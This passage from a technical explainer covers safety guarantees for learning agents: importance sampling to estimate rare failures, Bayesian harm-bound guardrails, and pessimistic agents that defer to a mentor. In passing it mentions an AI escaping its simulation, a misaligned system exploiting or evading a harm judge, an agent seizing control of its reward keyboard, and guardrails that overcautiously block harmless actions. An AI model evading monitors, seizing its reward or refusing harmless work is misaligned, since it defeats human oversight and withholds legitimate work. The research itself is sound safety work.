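Even a linear dependence on G is much worse than the logarithmic dependence on 1/w in the forecasting bounds. If a learner's guess gives the true risk distribution a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, G is about 10³⁰, and sampling from the guess is no better than waiting for the catastrophe.

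### Where a guess can come from

Researchers who estimate rare failures use the same method and have found several ways to produce the guess. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned it from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often and, the researchers assume, in related ways. One of their agents controls a simulated humanoid that has to stay upright. A typical fully trained version fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Estimating its failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent confidence, took 510,000 episodes with random testing and 15,000 with sampling from the guess.

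Uesato and colleagues also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the agent, a task close to the learner's in the exploration phase. Under random testing, 36 of the 50 had never fallen by the end, so random testing could not distinguish between them. The guided method picked a version more than three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

For language models, the guess can be an altered copy of the model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, shift a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then reweight the results. This matches the estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the copy's weights instead. They tested this on more than 300 events with probabilities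 as low as 10⁻⁹. Among the events they could verify best, those with probabilities below 10⁻⁷ took on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the computation for training.

If the guess satisfies the grain condition, the variance formula that Yang and colleagues use implies that an estimate from n samples has a variance of at most (G − 1)/n times the square of the true probability. With G = 100, 9,900 samples are enough for a standard error of 10 per cent of the true probability, however rare the event is. Direct sampling needs about 10¹¹ samples to reach the same accuracy for an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹.

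### A grain for every arm and input

None of these methods guarantees that the condition holds, and the data can't confirm it. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 explosions at the plant follow a power cut and only one follows contamination, but the guess assigns a weight of 1 per cent to contaminated mornings and one in a billion to power cuts. In 10,000 samples, the controller draws about 100 contaminated mornings and almost certainly no power cut. It estimates the expected damage of the fast setting at 0.1 units a day instead of 100 and the payoff at 0.8, so it ranks the fast setting above the slow one. Every contaminated morning gives the same estimate of 10 units, so the samples don't reveal the error.

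More samples won't correct the mistake. Ordinary importance sampling is at least right on average, because each of the rare power cuts the learner drew would add about 10¹¹ units to the estimate. The cap makes learning fast if the grain condition holds, but if the condition fails, it hides the danger by cutting this addition to 110 units. Power cuts then raise the average penalty by only about a ten-millionth of a unit.

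A failure of the condition matters most on very dangerous arms. If an arm's true damage is at most ε + b, the learner can't overvalue it by more than ε + b, but if the damage is much greater, the error can approach 1/τ. When there are many arms, the learner also tends to favour those whose dangers the guess misses, because they look better than they are.

Mixing in some samples from p offers limited protection. If half of the samples come from p, the estimator needs at most about twice as many samples as direct sampling, however poor the guess. Uesato and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, running both estimators in parallel. These safeguards don't help when a catastrophe is too rare for direct sampling. Angell and colleagues mix the original model into the guess at every token (word fragment) rather than for whole answers. This keeps the correction factor finite, but if the original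 model's share is one half, the factor can double with every token and could reach 10³⁰ over 100 tokens.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no guess because it samples only from the original distribution. The method periodically moves its sampling budget towards partial answers that seem more likely to end in the rare event. It still depends on recognising such answers early, so it would fail on a catastrophe that gives no warning.

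### A known and fixed distribution of inputs

The correction for importance sampling uses p(x), so an error in p carries over directly to the damage estimate. If contaminated mornings are ten times as common as the engineers believe, the true damage is ten times the estimate. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid needing each input's exact probability by sampling from a fitted model of the network's internal activations, but errors in that model then bias the result. They also report that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. When the evaluation penalises underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, a competing method that tends to overestimate can score better than theirs.

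Small changes in the inputs can also change the risk a great deal. Angell and colleagues reworded harmful requests without trying to trick the models. In one case, the rewording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. An arm that is safe on one distribution of requests may therefore be dangerous on a similar one. *Online Learning 3*, the sequel that introduced online checks, calls the earlier model oversimplified because it fixes the distribution and separates exploration cleanly from deployment.

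### A riskless arm and harmless exploration

As with online checks, the best arm may carry a small risk. If its net payoff is −d, the proof works with a cap of G(ε + b + d). If d is 100, the cap rises from 110 to 10,110, and the range-based sample size grows by a factor of about 8,300.

Exploration also has to be harmless, since the learner seeks out the inputs most likely to cause a catastrophe. *Online Learning 2* describes exploring through simulations or human evaluation, and notes that the method fails if an AI system can escape its simulation. The learner must also observe the true risk of each proposed action. Angell and colleagues use another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and warn that a capable misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that such a judge misses. The learner would then record a risk of zero even if its guess led it to an input that causes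 a catastrophe.

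## Risk estimates from a Bayesian prior, and how much they overshoot

A Bayesian agent can estimate the risk of catastrophe from the same hypotheses it uses to predict everything else. As we have seen, if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, its posterior weight stays above δw forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on the probability that an action causes harm. They propose a guardrail, a program that blocks any action an agent proposes if the bound for that action exceeds some threshold.

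A committee of wise people who hold different theories about the world illustrates the idea. The theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine of the ten members put the chance that an action causes harm at one in a million, and the tenth puts it at 20 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, which is ten times too low if the tenth member is right. To be sure of not underestimating the risk, the committee must adopt the highest estimate. But if one of the other nine is right, that estimate is 200,000 times too high.

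For any given action, a long enough list of hypotheses will include one that predicts disaster. The agent therefore has to exclude implausible hypotheses without excluding the true one.

### Independent observations

In the easiest case, the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two hypotheses are the same. The posterior weight of the true hypothesis then tends to 1, so from some round onwards it exceeds every rival's weight. For each proposed action, the guardrail multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and selects the hypothesis with the largest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that once the true hypothesis outweighs every rival, the selected hypothesis predicts at least as high a probability of harm as the true one. If the guardrail selects a rival, that rival has less weight than the true hypothesis but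 at least as large a product, so it must predict at least as high a probability of harm.

The theorem leaves open how long this takes. Suppose the true chance of an explosion on the chemical plant's fast setting is one in ten million a day. The controller gives this hypothesis a weight of 0.01 and gives 0.99 to a rival that puts the chance at one in a hundred million. Weight times risk is about ten times larger for the rival, so the guardrail selects it and underestimates the risk by a factor of ten. Uneventful days slightly favour the rival, and only an explosion can raise the true hypothesis's weight relative to the rival's. It will usually take at least two explosions before the guardrail selects the true hypothesis, so the guarantee would usually come too late to be of much use to the plant's owner.

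Independence is also unrealistic, because an agent that learns changes its behaviour, and its behaviour affects what it observes.

### The plausible set

Without independence, the weight of the truth need not tend to 1, but the lower limit of δw still applies. A harm bound follows at once. The product for the true hypothesis can't exceed the largest product on the list, so dividing the largest product by the smallest weight the truth could have gives

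true risk ≤ max (posterior weight × predicted harm) / (δw).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds in every round and for every action. Bengio and colleagues call it the weak bound, and it is often loose. With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, dividing by δw multiplies the largest product by 2,000. If a hypothesis with half of the posterior weight predicts a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, the bound already reaches 1 and is of no use to the guardrail.

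A better bound uses only the hypotheses in a plausible set. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, heaviest first, and call the weights v₁, v₂ and so on. The nth hypothesis belongs to the set if

vₙ ≥ α · (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. For example, let the weights be 0.4, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.15, and let α be 0.3. The hypothesis with a weight of 0.25 has 38 per cent of the combined weight of the top two, so it is in the set. The next has only 24 per cent of the combined weight of the top three, so it is out. This share can only fall further down the ranking, so the set always consists of the top few hypotheses. It is never empty, and it is finite even if the list is infinite.

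If α is less than δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the truth in every round. The reason is that the truth's weight stays at or above δw, which is more than α, and the combined weight on the right-hand side is at most 1. In all such runs,

true risk ≤ the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis in the plausible set.

In the example where the weak bound was 1, this bound is 0.1 per cent if no other plausible hypothesis is more alarming.

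The set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which uses it for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator.

The probability of 1 − δ applies to whole runs, including runs in which the guardrail blocks everything. *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* (2026) has a similar theorem for an agent that acts only if every causal model still under consideration predicts a benefit. The theorem limits the probability that the agent both acts and does harm but, as the paper warns, not the probability of harm given that the agent acts. Suppose a guardrail lets the agent act in only 10 per cent of runs, and these include the 5 per cent in which the plausible set excludes the truth. The bound can then fail in half of the runs in which the agent acts.

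Bengio and colleagues also consider what happens if the system that records harm can break down. One hypothesis might describe when harm occurs, and another when the system records it. As long as the recorder works, the two make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish them. If the recorder fails, the data fit the hypothesis about records better, even though it is wrong. But if α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the plausible set until the first failure. If tampering with the recorder counts as harm under the hypothesis about real harm, a guardrail that takes the maximum over the set can block the first attempt at tampering.

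### The exploding bandit

To test the guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a bandit that can explode. Each episode has ten arms, each with a label of ten binary digits that the agent can see. An arm's mean reward is the number of positions in which both its label and a hidden string of ten binary digits have a 1. Individual rewards vary around this mean with a standard deviation of 1. The simulation draws new labels and a new hidden string at random for every episode. The agent initially gives equal weight to all 1,024 possible hidden strings, so w is about 0.001. It picks arms at random, favouring those with high expected rewards.

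The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a fixed level, roughly the best arm's mean reward in an average episode, so the agent can't pursue high rewards without risk. An arm whose mean equals that level causes an explosion on half of its pulls, and the risk falls to 10 per cent when the arm's mean is about 1.3 units lower. An explosion ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 25 rounds, or sooner if the guardrail rejects every arm.

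All the guardrails reject an arm when its estimated risk exceeds a threshold, but they estimate the risk differently. The table summarises the results over 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Risk estimate | Deaths and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Prediction of the true hypothesis | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, many at 0.1 |
| Posterior average | Average prediction, weighted by the posterior | No deaths at low thresholds; frequent deaths at higher ones, generally with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
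| Rule for independent data | Prediction of the hypothesis with the largest product | Very cautious, like the plausible set with α near 0 |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Highest prediction in a large set | Rejects almost every arm, so few deaths and little reward |
| Plausible set, middling α | Highest prediction in a smaller set | Similar to the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
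| Plausible set, α near 1 | Prediction of one or a few leading hypotheses | Rarely rejects an arm; frequent deaths |

The cheating guardrail does badly at a threshold of 0.1 because small risks accumulate. If every pull had a 10 per cent chance of an explosion, the agent would have a 93 per cent chance of dying within 25 rounds. At this threshold, raising α makes the agent take more risk, which increases its total reward up to a point. Beyond that point, early deaths become so common that the total reward falls.

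According to the theorem, the estimate is high enough with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 1 − 1,024α here. This bound is positive only if α is below about 0.001, and a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. The theorem seems to guarantee nothing for the settings that let the agent earn a lot.

The theorem may still be too pessimistic about those settings. Bengio and colleagues checked this with an agent that picked arms uniformly at random, with no rejections or deaths. For larger values of α, the estimates were high enough far more often than the theorem requires. But on arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually made the estimate too low. The estimates did well overall because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters least.

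### Adding up the overestimates

The bandit model with checks requires the overestimates to stay within a constant factor H of the ideal total. None of the papers on Bayesian harm bounds addresses whether its estimates meet this condition, but a partial answer follows from standard results.

The derivation uses the weak bound. Let c be the true probability of harm in some round and m the average probability of harm under the agent's posterior. The estimate e is the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by δw. The largest product can't exceed the sum of all the products, which is m, so

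e ≤ m/(δw).

We now need to compare m with c. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so writing √m as √c + (√m − √c) gives

m ≤ 2c + 2(√m − √c)².

The last square is at most the squared Hellinger distance between the true probabilities for that round and the agent's forecast. As we have seen, these distances have an expected total of at most ln(1/w) over all rounds, a limit that *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also derives for Bayesian mixtures. Therefore

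E[Σ e] ≤ (2/(δw)) · (E[Σ c] + ln(1/w)).

With w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the factor 2/(δw) is 4,000 and ln(1/w) is about 4.6. If every action is harmless, the estimates add up to at most about 18,400 in expectation, however long the run. Over a million rounds, that is an average of less than 2 per cent per round. For ordinary harms, the Bayesian estimates therefore nearly satisfy the condition, with an H of 4,000 and a fixed additive allowance. Some runs can exceed the bound on the expected total, but the high-probability bound by Lattimore and colleagues shows that in at least 95 per cent of runs, the same formula holds with 10.6 in place of 4.6.

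Most of the factor of 4,000 comes from dividing by δw, which is needed to avoid underestimates. The posterior average m adds up to much less. A slightly more careful version of the argument limits its expected total to

(√E[Σ c] + √ln(1/w))².

If the true risks add up to 100, this is about 148. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* has a result of the same form, in which a Bayesian predictor's total loss exceeds a fully informed predictor's by something on the order of the square root of the informed predictor's loss. But the posterior average can be far too low in a single round, as it was in the committee.

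The limit on the total also applies if the estimate is the highest risk predicted by any hypothesis with a posterior weight of at least δw, because no such hypothesis can predict a risk above m/(δw). The plausible set may contain hypotheses with less weight than this, so its estimates may add up to more than the limit.

The derivation assumes that the agent finds out in every round whether harm occurred. The harm bounds hold without this assumption, even if harm never appears in the data, as long as each hypothesis predicts how likely harm is. But if two hypotheses agree about everything the agent observes and disagree only about unobserved harm, no data will distinguish them. The overestimates can then stay at the same level indefinitely, so their total can grow linearly with the number of rounds.

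### From harm probabilities to checking rates

To use these estimates in the model with checks, we have to divide them by zτ, the cap times the risk tolerance, and replace any result above 1 by 1. Rounds in which the true risk is at or above the cap cause no difficulty, since the ideal rate is already 1. In the other rounds, dividing the true risks by zτ gives the ideal checking rates, so 4,000 can serve as H. But the additive term has to be divided by zτ as well, so the allowance becomes

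A = 2 ln(1/w)/(δwzτ).

At the plant, with a cap of 500 and a τ of 10⁻⁹, the allowance is about 37 billion checks, enough for one check a day for 100 million years. With a cap of 10 and a τ of 10⁻²⁰, it is 1.8 × 10²³ checks. An allowance larger than the number of rounds imposes no limit, because a learner can check every round without exceeding it.

A tighter proof would not help much, because trials give very little information about rare events. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists how many failure-free trials are needed to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that a failure rate is below a given level: 29 for a rate of 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. The number is about three divided by the rate, so showing that a setting's risk is below the plant's zτ of 5 × 10⁻⁷ would take about six million clean days. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026)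 reaches a similar conclusion about posterior odds. It takes 458 harmless trials to shift the odds tenfold from a harm rate of 1 per cent towards one half as high, and this number also grows in inverse proportion to the rate.

The factor of 4,000 is too small for catastrophes because it is based on a δ of 0.05, which allows a 5 per cent chance that the estimates are too low at some point. In the model with checks, the probability of a catastrophe over a million rounds was at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. If the chance of an underestimate must be that small, the factor 2/(δw) rises to 8 × 10¹⁵.

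The learner in this model also observes nothing in deployment rounds, so its posterior changes only after checks. Forecasting errors therefore count towards the limit of ln(1/w) only when a check occurs. If the learner checks with probability at least γ in every round, the errors over all rounds can add up to ln(1/w)/γ, which is ten times the original limit when γ = 0.1. This increase matters much less than the division by zτ.

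### Observing the risk instead of the outcome

*Online Learning 3* avoids most of this difficulty by assuming that a check reveals the catastrophe risk itself. At the plant, the engineers would learn that a run has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing an explosion, whereas a single simulation would show them only whether that run exploded. One check that reveals the risk can distinguish 10⁻⁷ from zero, which would otherwise take tens of millions of days.

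A counting argument shows how much this helps. Suppose there are n hypotheses, one of them true, and each predicts the exact risk of every arm in every round. The learner discards any hypothesis that a check contradicts and bases its checking rate on the highest risk that the remaining ones predict. It never discards the truth, so its estimates are never too low, and there is no need for a δ. Whenever the estimated rate is too high, a check will contradict at least one false hypothesis. At most n − 1 such checks can occur. The expected number of checks in those rounds is at least the sum of the estimated rates, so these rates add up to at most n − 1 in expectation. In all other rounds the estimated rate equals the ideal one. Therefore

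E[Σ â] ≤ E[Σ a] + n − 1.

The risk tolerance no longer appears in the bound. The table compares the two kinds of observation for a prior weight of 0.01, with δ = 0.05 where the bound depends on δ.

| What the learner observes | H | Allowance at the plant (τ = 10⁻⁹, z = 500) | Allowance if τ = 10⁻²⁰ and z = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether harm occurred, in every round | 4,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10²³ |
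| Whether harm occurred, in checks only, with γ = 0.1 | 4,000 | 3.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ |
| The exact risk, in checks only, with 100 hypotheses | 1 | 99 | 99 |

The allowance grows in proportion to the number of hypotheses, so the argument is useless for a list of 10³⁰ hypotheses.

The model with checks also requires someone who can measure the risk. It is realistic if the engineers can calculate the risk from the pressure and temperature of a proposed run. If they can only simulate the run many times and count the explosions, a single check of the fast setting takes tens of millions of simulations, and the engineers face the difficulty instead of the learner. *Online Learning 3* acknowledges that risk estimates would be very difficult to obtain and would generally require a lot of data, perhaps with labels from simulations or human operators.

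### Safe actions that the guardrail refuses

The limit on the total applies to actions whose outcomes the agent observes. But when a guardrail blocks an action, there is usually no outcome to observe.

A guardrail can therefore block a harmless action for ever, just as the controller never tried the harmless new setting whose risk it overestimated. Suppose a false hypothesis with a posterior weight of 0.001 gives that setting a 50 per cent chance of exploding each day but is right about everything else. If α is 0.0004, this hypothesis is in the plausible set, so a guardrail with any threshold below 50 per cent blocks the setting. Two days on the new setting without an explosion would remove the hypothesis from the set, but days on the slow setting leave its weight unchanged.

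Bengio and colleagues' first open problem is whether it is possible to limit how much overestimating risk hampers the agent. They note that some simple hypotheses might fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio calls the goal "moderate overcautiousness" in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

If the agent could see what a blocked action would have done, for instance in a simulation, the derivation above would bound the number of refusals. The guardrail refuses an action only when the estimate exceeds the threshold, so the number of refusals is at most the sum of the estimates divided by the threshold. For harmless actions and a threshold of 1 per cent, the expected number of refusals is at most about 1.8 million. If a refusal earns nothing, as in Liaw and Plaut's model, the agent loses the reward of each blocked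 action.

An agent may lose much less by refusing if each refusal produces useful evidence. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act and learns from what they do. The probability of asking tends to zero. In a simulated travel agency, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of the demonstrator and an α of 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of about 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit.

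### The problem of building the oracle

All these bounds assume that the guardrail can compute the posterior. In the announcement of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author acknowledges that obtaining a Bayesian oracle that can do this is the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs", which is less than a formal proof of safety. Bengio hopes to train neural networks to approximate the posterior, and argues that the approximation would improve with more computing power even without more data.

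Even with a good approximation of the posterior, the guardrail would face a difficult search for the most alarming plausible hypothesis about each proposed action, while the agent waits. Bengio and colleagues expect the set of plausible hypotheses to be much harder to approximate than the posterior. A complete hypothesis may be too large to handle, so they suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Someone must also translate an ordinary-language description of harm into an event with a probability. The trained estimator will make mistakes, which the agent that proposes the actions might learn to exploit.

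In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider the danger that training produces an estimator that is wrong in a systematically harmful way. Such an estimator would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions to defeat the guardrail. They argue that such estimators are rare, and that training won't favour them if it never rewards a prediction for its consequences. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one.

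Their guardrail also accounts for the risk of abstaining. It blocks an action if the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), are too much higher for acting than for abstaining. If acting has a 2 per cent risk and abstaining a 1 per cent risk, the difference is only 0.7. If the risks are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², the difference is 6.9. This guardrail may therefore allow the first action and block the second, while a fixed threshold of 1.5 per cent would do the opposite.

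This guarantee applies to the harm predicted by the ideal posterior, whereas the earlier bounds applied to harm under the true hypothesis. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, the posterior may underestimate it, and the guardrail can then allow a dangerous action even if the estimator matches the posterior exactly.

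## Agents that plan for the worst plausible world

A guardrail can only block actions that another agent proposes. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent applies similar caution to its own plans. It looks for the policy that would do best in the worst world it still finds plausible, and it can instead ask a mentor, either a human or a policy the designer already knows to be safe, to choose an action.

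### Choosing an action or asking

The agent judges a policy by its value, a discounted average of future rewards in which later rewards count for less. Rewards and values both lie between 0 and 1. A policy's value depends on which hypothesis about the environment is true and on what has happened so far. In each round, the agent takes four steps.

1. It ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps the heaviest ones until their combined weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
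2. It gives each policy a pessimistic value, which is the lowest value the policy has under any hypothesis it kept, and finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
3. It draws one hypothesis about the environment and one model of the mentor at random, according to their posterior weights, and works out how well the mentor would do if both were right.
4. It asks the mentor to act if the mentor's value exceeds the best pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the best pessimistic value is zero. Otherwise, it follows its own policy.

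Suppose the controller of the chemical plant has three hypotheses, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Under the two heavier ones, the fast setting is harmless and has a value of 0.9. Under the lightest, it destroys the plant at once and has a value of 0. The slow setting has a value of 0.5 under all three. If β is 0.85, the controller keeps only the two heavier hypotheses and picks the fast setting. If β is 0.95, it has to keep all three, so the fast setting's pessimistic value drops to 0 and the controller picks the slow setting.

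Suppose that β is 0.95 and that the controller draws the heaviest hypothesis together with a model in which the mentor always runs the fast setting. The mentor's value is then 0.9, 0.4 more than the best pessimistic value. If the controller draws its margin evenly between 0 and 2, one of the options Cohen and Hutter mention, it asks for help with probability 0.2. If the mentor then runs the fast setting, the controller learns from the result, whereas the pessimistic customers on the review site got stuck because nobody bought the better product.

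### Catching up with the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds that of the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that tends to zero. They also prove that the probability that the agent asks for help tends to zero. The proofs assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy both have positive prior weight, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive level.

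The argument starts from the fact that, as a Bayesian agent gathers data, each of its hypotheses either comes to agree with the truth about what the agent will observe or loses all its weight. So eventually every hypothesis the agent keeps is right about the consequences of the agent's own policy.

Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The true environment and the true mentor model keep some minimum weight, so the agent would go on drawing this pair and asking for help. Sometimes it would ask in several consecutive rounds, and so learn what follows from obeying the mentor for longer and longer stretches. If the mentor's advantage came from those rounds, following the mentor would have a higher pessimistic value than the agent's own policy, which is impossible because the agent already has the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The advantage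 would therefore have to lie further and further in the future, where discounting makes it smaller than the fixed amount.

The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives ½, and the mentor picks between them by flipping a fair coin. For any value of β, the agent picks heads more than half the time in the long run.

However, the comparison with the mentor always starts from the position the agent has reached. If the agent has already blown up the plant, the mentor can't get much reward from there either, and the theorem still holds. Ordinary regret has the same problem with traps. Cohen and Hutter therefore need a separate theorem to show that the agent avoids catastrophes.

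### Causing something for the first time

The safety theorem is about events that have never happened before. An event E is any condition on the history and the current action that a program can check, such as "this action causes an explosion". The theorem puts the probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time at no more than

(1 − β)/(c_E · w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment.

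To prove this, take a hypothesis that copies the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward from then on. The constant c_E is the prior weight of this hypothesis divided by w.

- Until E happens, the copy and the truth make identical predictions, so the data raise or lower their weights by the same factor. If the truth has a weight of v, the copy has a weight of c_E · v.
- By the martingale bound, v stays above δw for ever with probability at least 1 − δ. The copy's weight then stays above c_E · δw.
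- The hypotheses that the agent leaves out have a combined weight of less than 1 − β. If c_E · δw is at least 1 − β, the agent therefore never leaves out the copy.
- Under the copy, a policy that causes E in the current round has a value of zero, so its pessimistic value is also zero. If any other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers it. If none has, the agent asks the mentor.

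Setting δ to (1 − β)/(c_E · w) gives the theorem. Cohen and Hutter sum it up as "pessimists respect precedent".

The designer doesn't have to define E or recognise it, as long as the agent's list contains the copy. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every hypothesis that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory. If a program can check for E with little enough time and memory, adding that check to the true environment keeps it within the limits, so the copy is on the list. For instance, if the list is rich enough, E can be the agent taking an action the mentor would never take, and the probability that this ever happens approaches zero as β approaches 1.

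Most unprecedented events are harmless. The first day of a new year, for example, has never happened before, and one of the agent's hypotheses may predict that all reward ends on that day. If the agent still holds this hypothesis when the day comes, every action has a pessimistic value of zero, and the agent asks the mentor to act. The plant keeps earning reward, which refutes the hypothesis. An agent with a β close to 1 may have to ask the mentor about many such events.

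Cohen and Hutter also suggest, in an informal argument, that pessimism could discourage an agent from taking control of its own reward. Suppose human operators type in the rewards at a keyboard. One hypothesis equates reward with whatever number somebody types, and another equates it with the operators' satisfaction. Both may fit the data equally well, and an ordinary Bayesian agent might gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses can't assign this plan a higher value than it has under the second hypothesis, and seizing the keyboard would presumably not satisfy the operators.

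### How close to 1 β has to be

Suppose w is 0.001, c_E is 0.01 and the designer accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷, so β must be at least 0.9999995. The agent may leave out hypotheses with a combined weight of at most one in two million. The table shows how this limit depends on the other numbers.

| Weight of the truth, w | Relative weight of the copy, c_E | Chance of failure | Weight the agent may leave out, 1 − β |
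|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 5% | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 5% | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 5% | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The last row takes its ceiling on the probability of catastrophe from the model with checks. If the prior halves the weight for every extra bit of description, an event that takes 20 extra bits to describe would typically have a c_E of about 10⁻⁶. So the agent is most reliable at avoiding events with short descriptions. A designer who can't describe a catastrophe won't know its c_E, and therefore can't tell whether β is high enough to prevent it.

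A single choice of β covers many events at once, because the proof fails only if the weight of the truth falls too low, and a weight high enough for one event is high enough for every event with the same or a larger c_E. In the first row, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of never causing, for the first time, any event with a c_E of at least 0.01.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a small w is less of a problem than it seems. If the mentor chooses the first N actions, the agent can use the resulting posterior as its prior, which may give the truth a much larger weight. This could move a designer from the first row of the table to the second. But the data from those actions don't affect c_E, because no observation can distinguish the copy from the truth until E happens. The copies also limit how large w can become. If there are 100 events with a c_E of 0.01 and none has happened, their copies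 together always weigh as much as the truth, so the weight of the truth can't exceed one half.

### When the mentor takes the last step

The theorem applies only to the agent's own actions. To conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen, the designer must also trust the mentor not to cause one. The coin example shows that this requires more trust than it might seem to.

Cohen and Hutter use an example to show that the agent doesn't become indistinguishable from the mentor as β approaches 1. An outside observer watches the choices and compares two hypotheses, that they come from a fair coin and that they come from a coin slightly biased towards heads. The observer would probably never become 99 per cent certain of the bias if the mentor made every choice, but is sure to reach that confidence with the agent in charge, because the agent favours heads.

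But the safety theorem also applies to this event. If β is high enough, the agent very probably won't make the last choice needed to convince the observer, so the mentor must make it. The mentor flips a fair coin as usual, gets heads and causes an event that would have been unlikely if the agent hadn't made so many of the earlier choices.

The same could happen at the plant. A mentor who runs the plant alone may never let the pressure get near the danger level. If the agent has let it rise to just below that level, one of the mentor's normally safe actions could cause an explosion. The mentor must therefore be safe even in situations that only the agent would bring about.

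### No limit on how long it takes

Both performance results concern the distant future. They don't bound how much reward the agent loses before it catches up with the mentor, or how often it asks for help. For example, if the probability of asking fell as 1/ln t, where t is the round number, it would tend to zero but still be about 7 per cent after a million rounds.

Cohen and Hutter explain that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. They knew of no finite performance bounds in such environments, except for bounds on how well an agent predicts the consequences of its own policy. They add that the strongest achievable standard is still an open problem. An agent that asks a mentor for help can have a finite regret bound under stronger assumptions about the environment.

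### A finite bound for an imitator

Imitating the mentor is easier than planning. The imitator designed by Cohen and colleagues needs to model only the demonstrator, not the environment. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it, and with the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator. It can't be expected to outperform the demonstrator, whereas Cohen and Hutter expect a 99 per cent pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor by exploiting patterns that are at least 99 per cent likely to be real but that humans often miss.

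In return for this limitation, the imitator has a finite bound. Let θ be the probability that it asks in a given round, w the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy, and α the number that determines which models count as plausible. With |A| available actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12)/α³.

The sum is over infinitely many rounds. θ is cubed because the imitator learns about the demonstrator only when it asks. If it saw the demonstrator act in every round, the same expression would bound the sum of θ². Since it sees the demonstrator act in only a fraction θ of the rounds, each term gains another factor of θ.

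The bound doesn't limit the total number of queries. If θ fell as 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6 over all time, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in a million rounds and would never stop asking altogether. In general, if S is the bound on the cubes, Hölder's inequality limits the expected number of queries in T rounds to

S^(1/3) · T^(2/3).

So the share of rounds with a query tends to zero, at a rate that depends on S. Suppose there are two actions and w is 0.01. The true model stays in the plausible set for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so a 95 per cent guarantee requires an α of 0.0005. S is then about 4 × 10¹³, and the limit on queries is below T only after about that many rounds, which would take more than a million years at one decision a second.

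The imitator can do much better in practice. For the simulated travel agency, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all half a million models start with equal weight, but the imitator asked for help only about 487 times per run.

### Keeping rare actions rare

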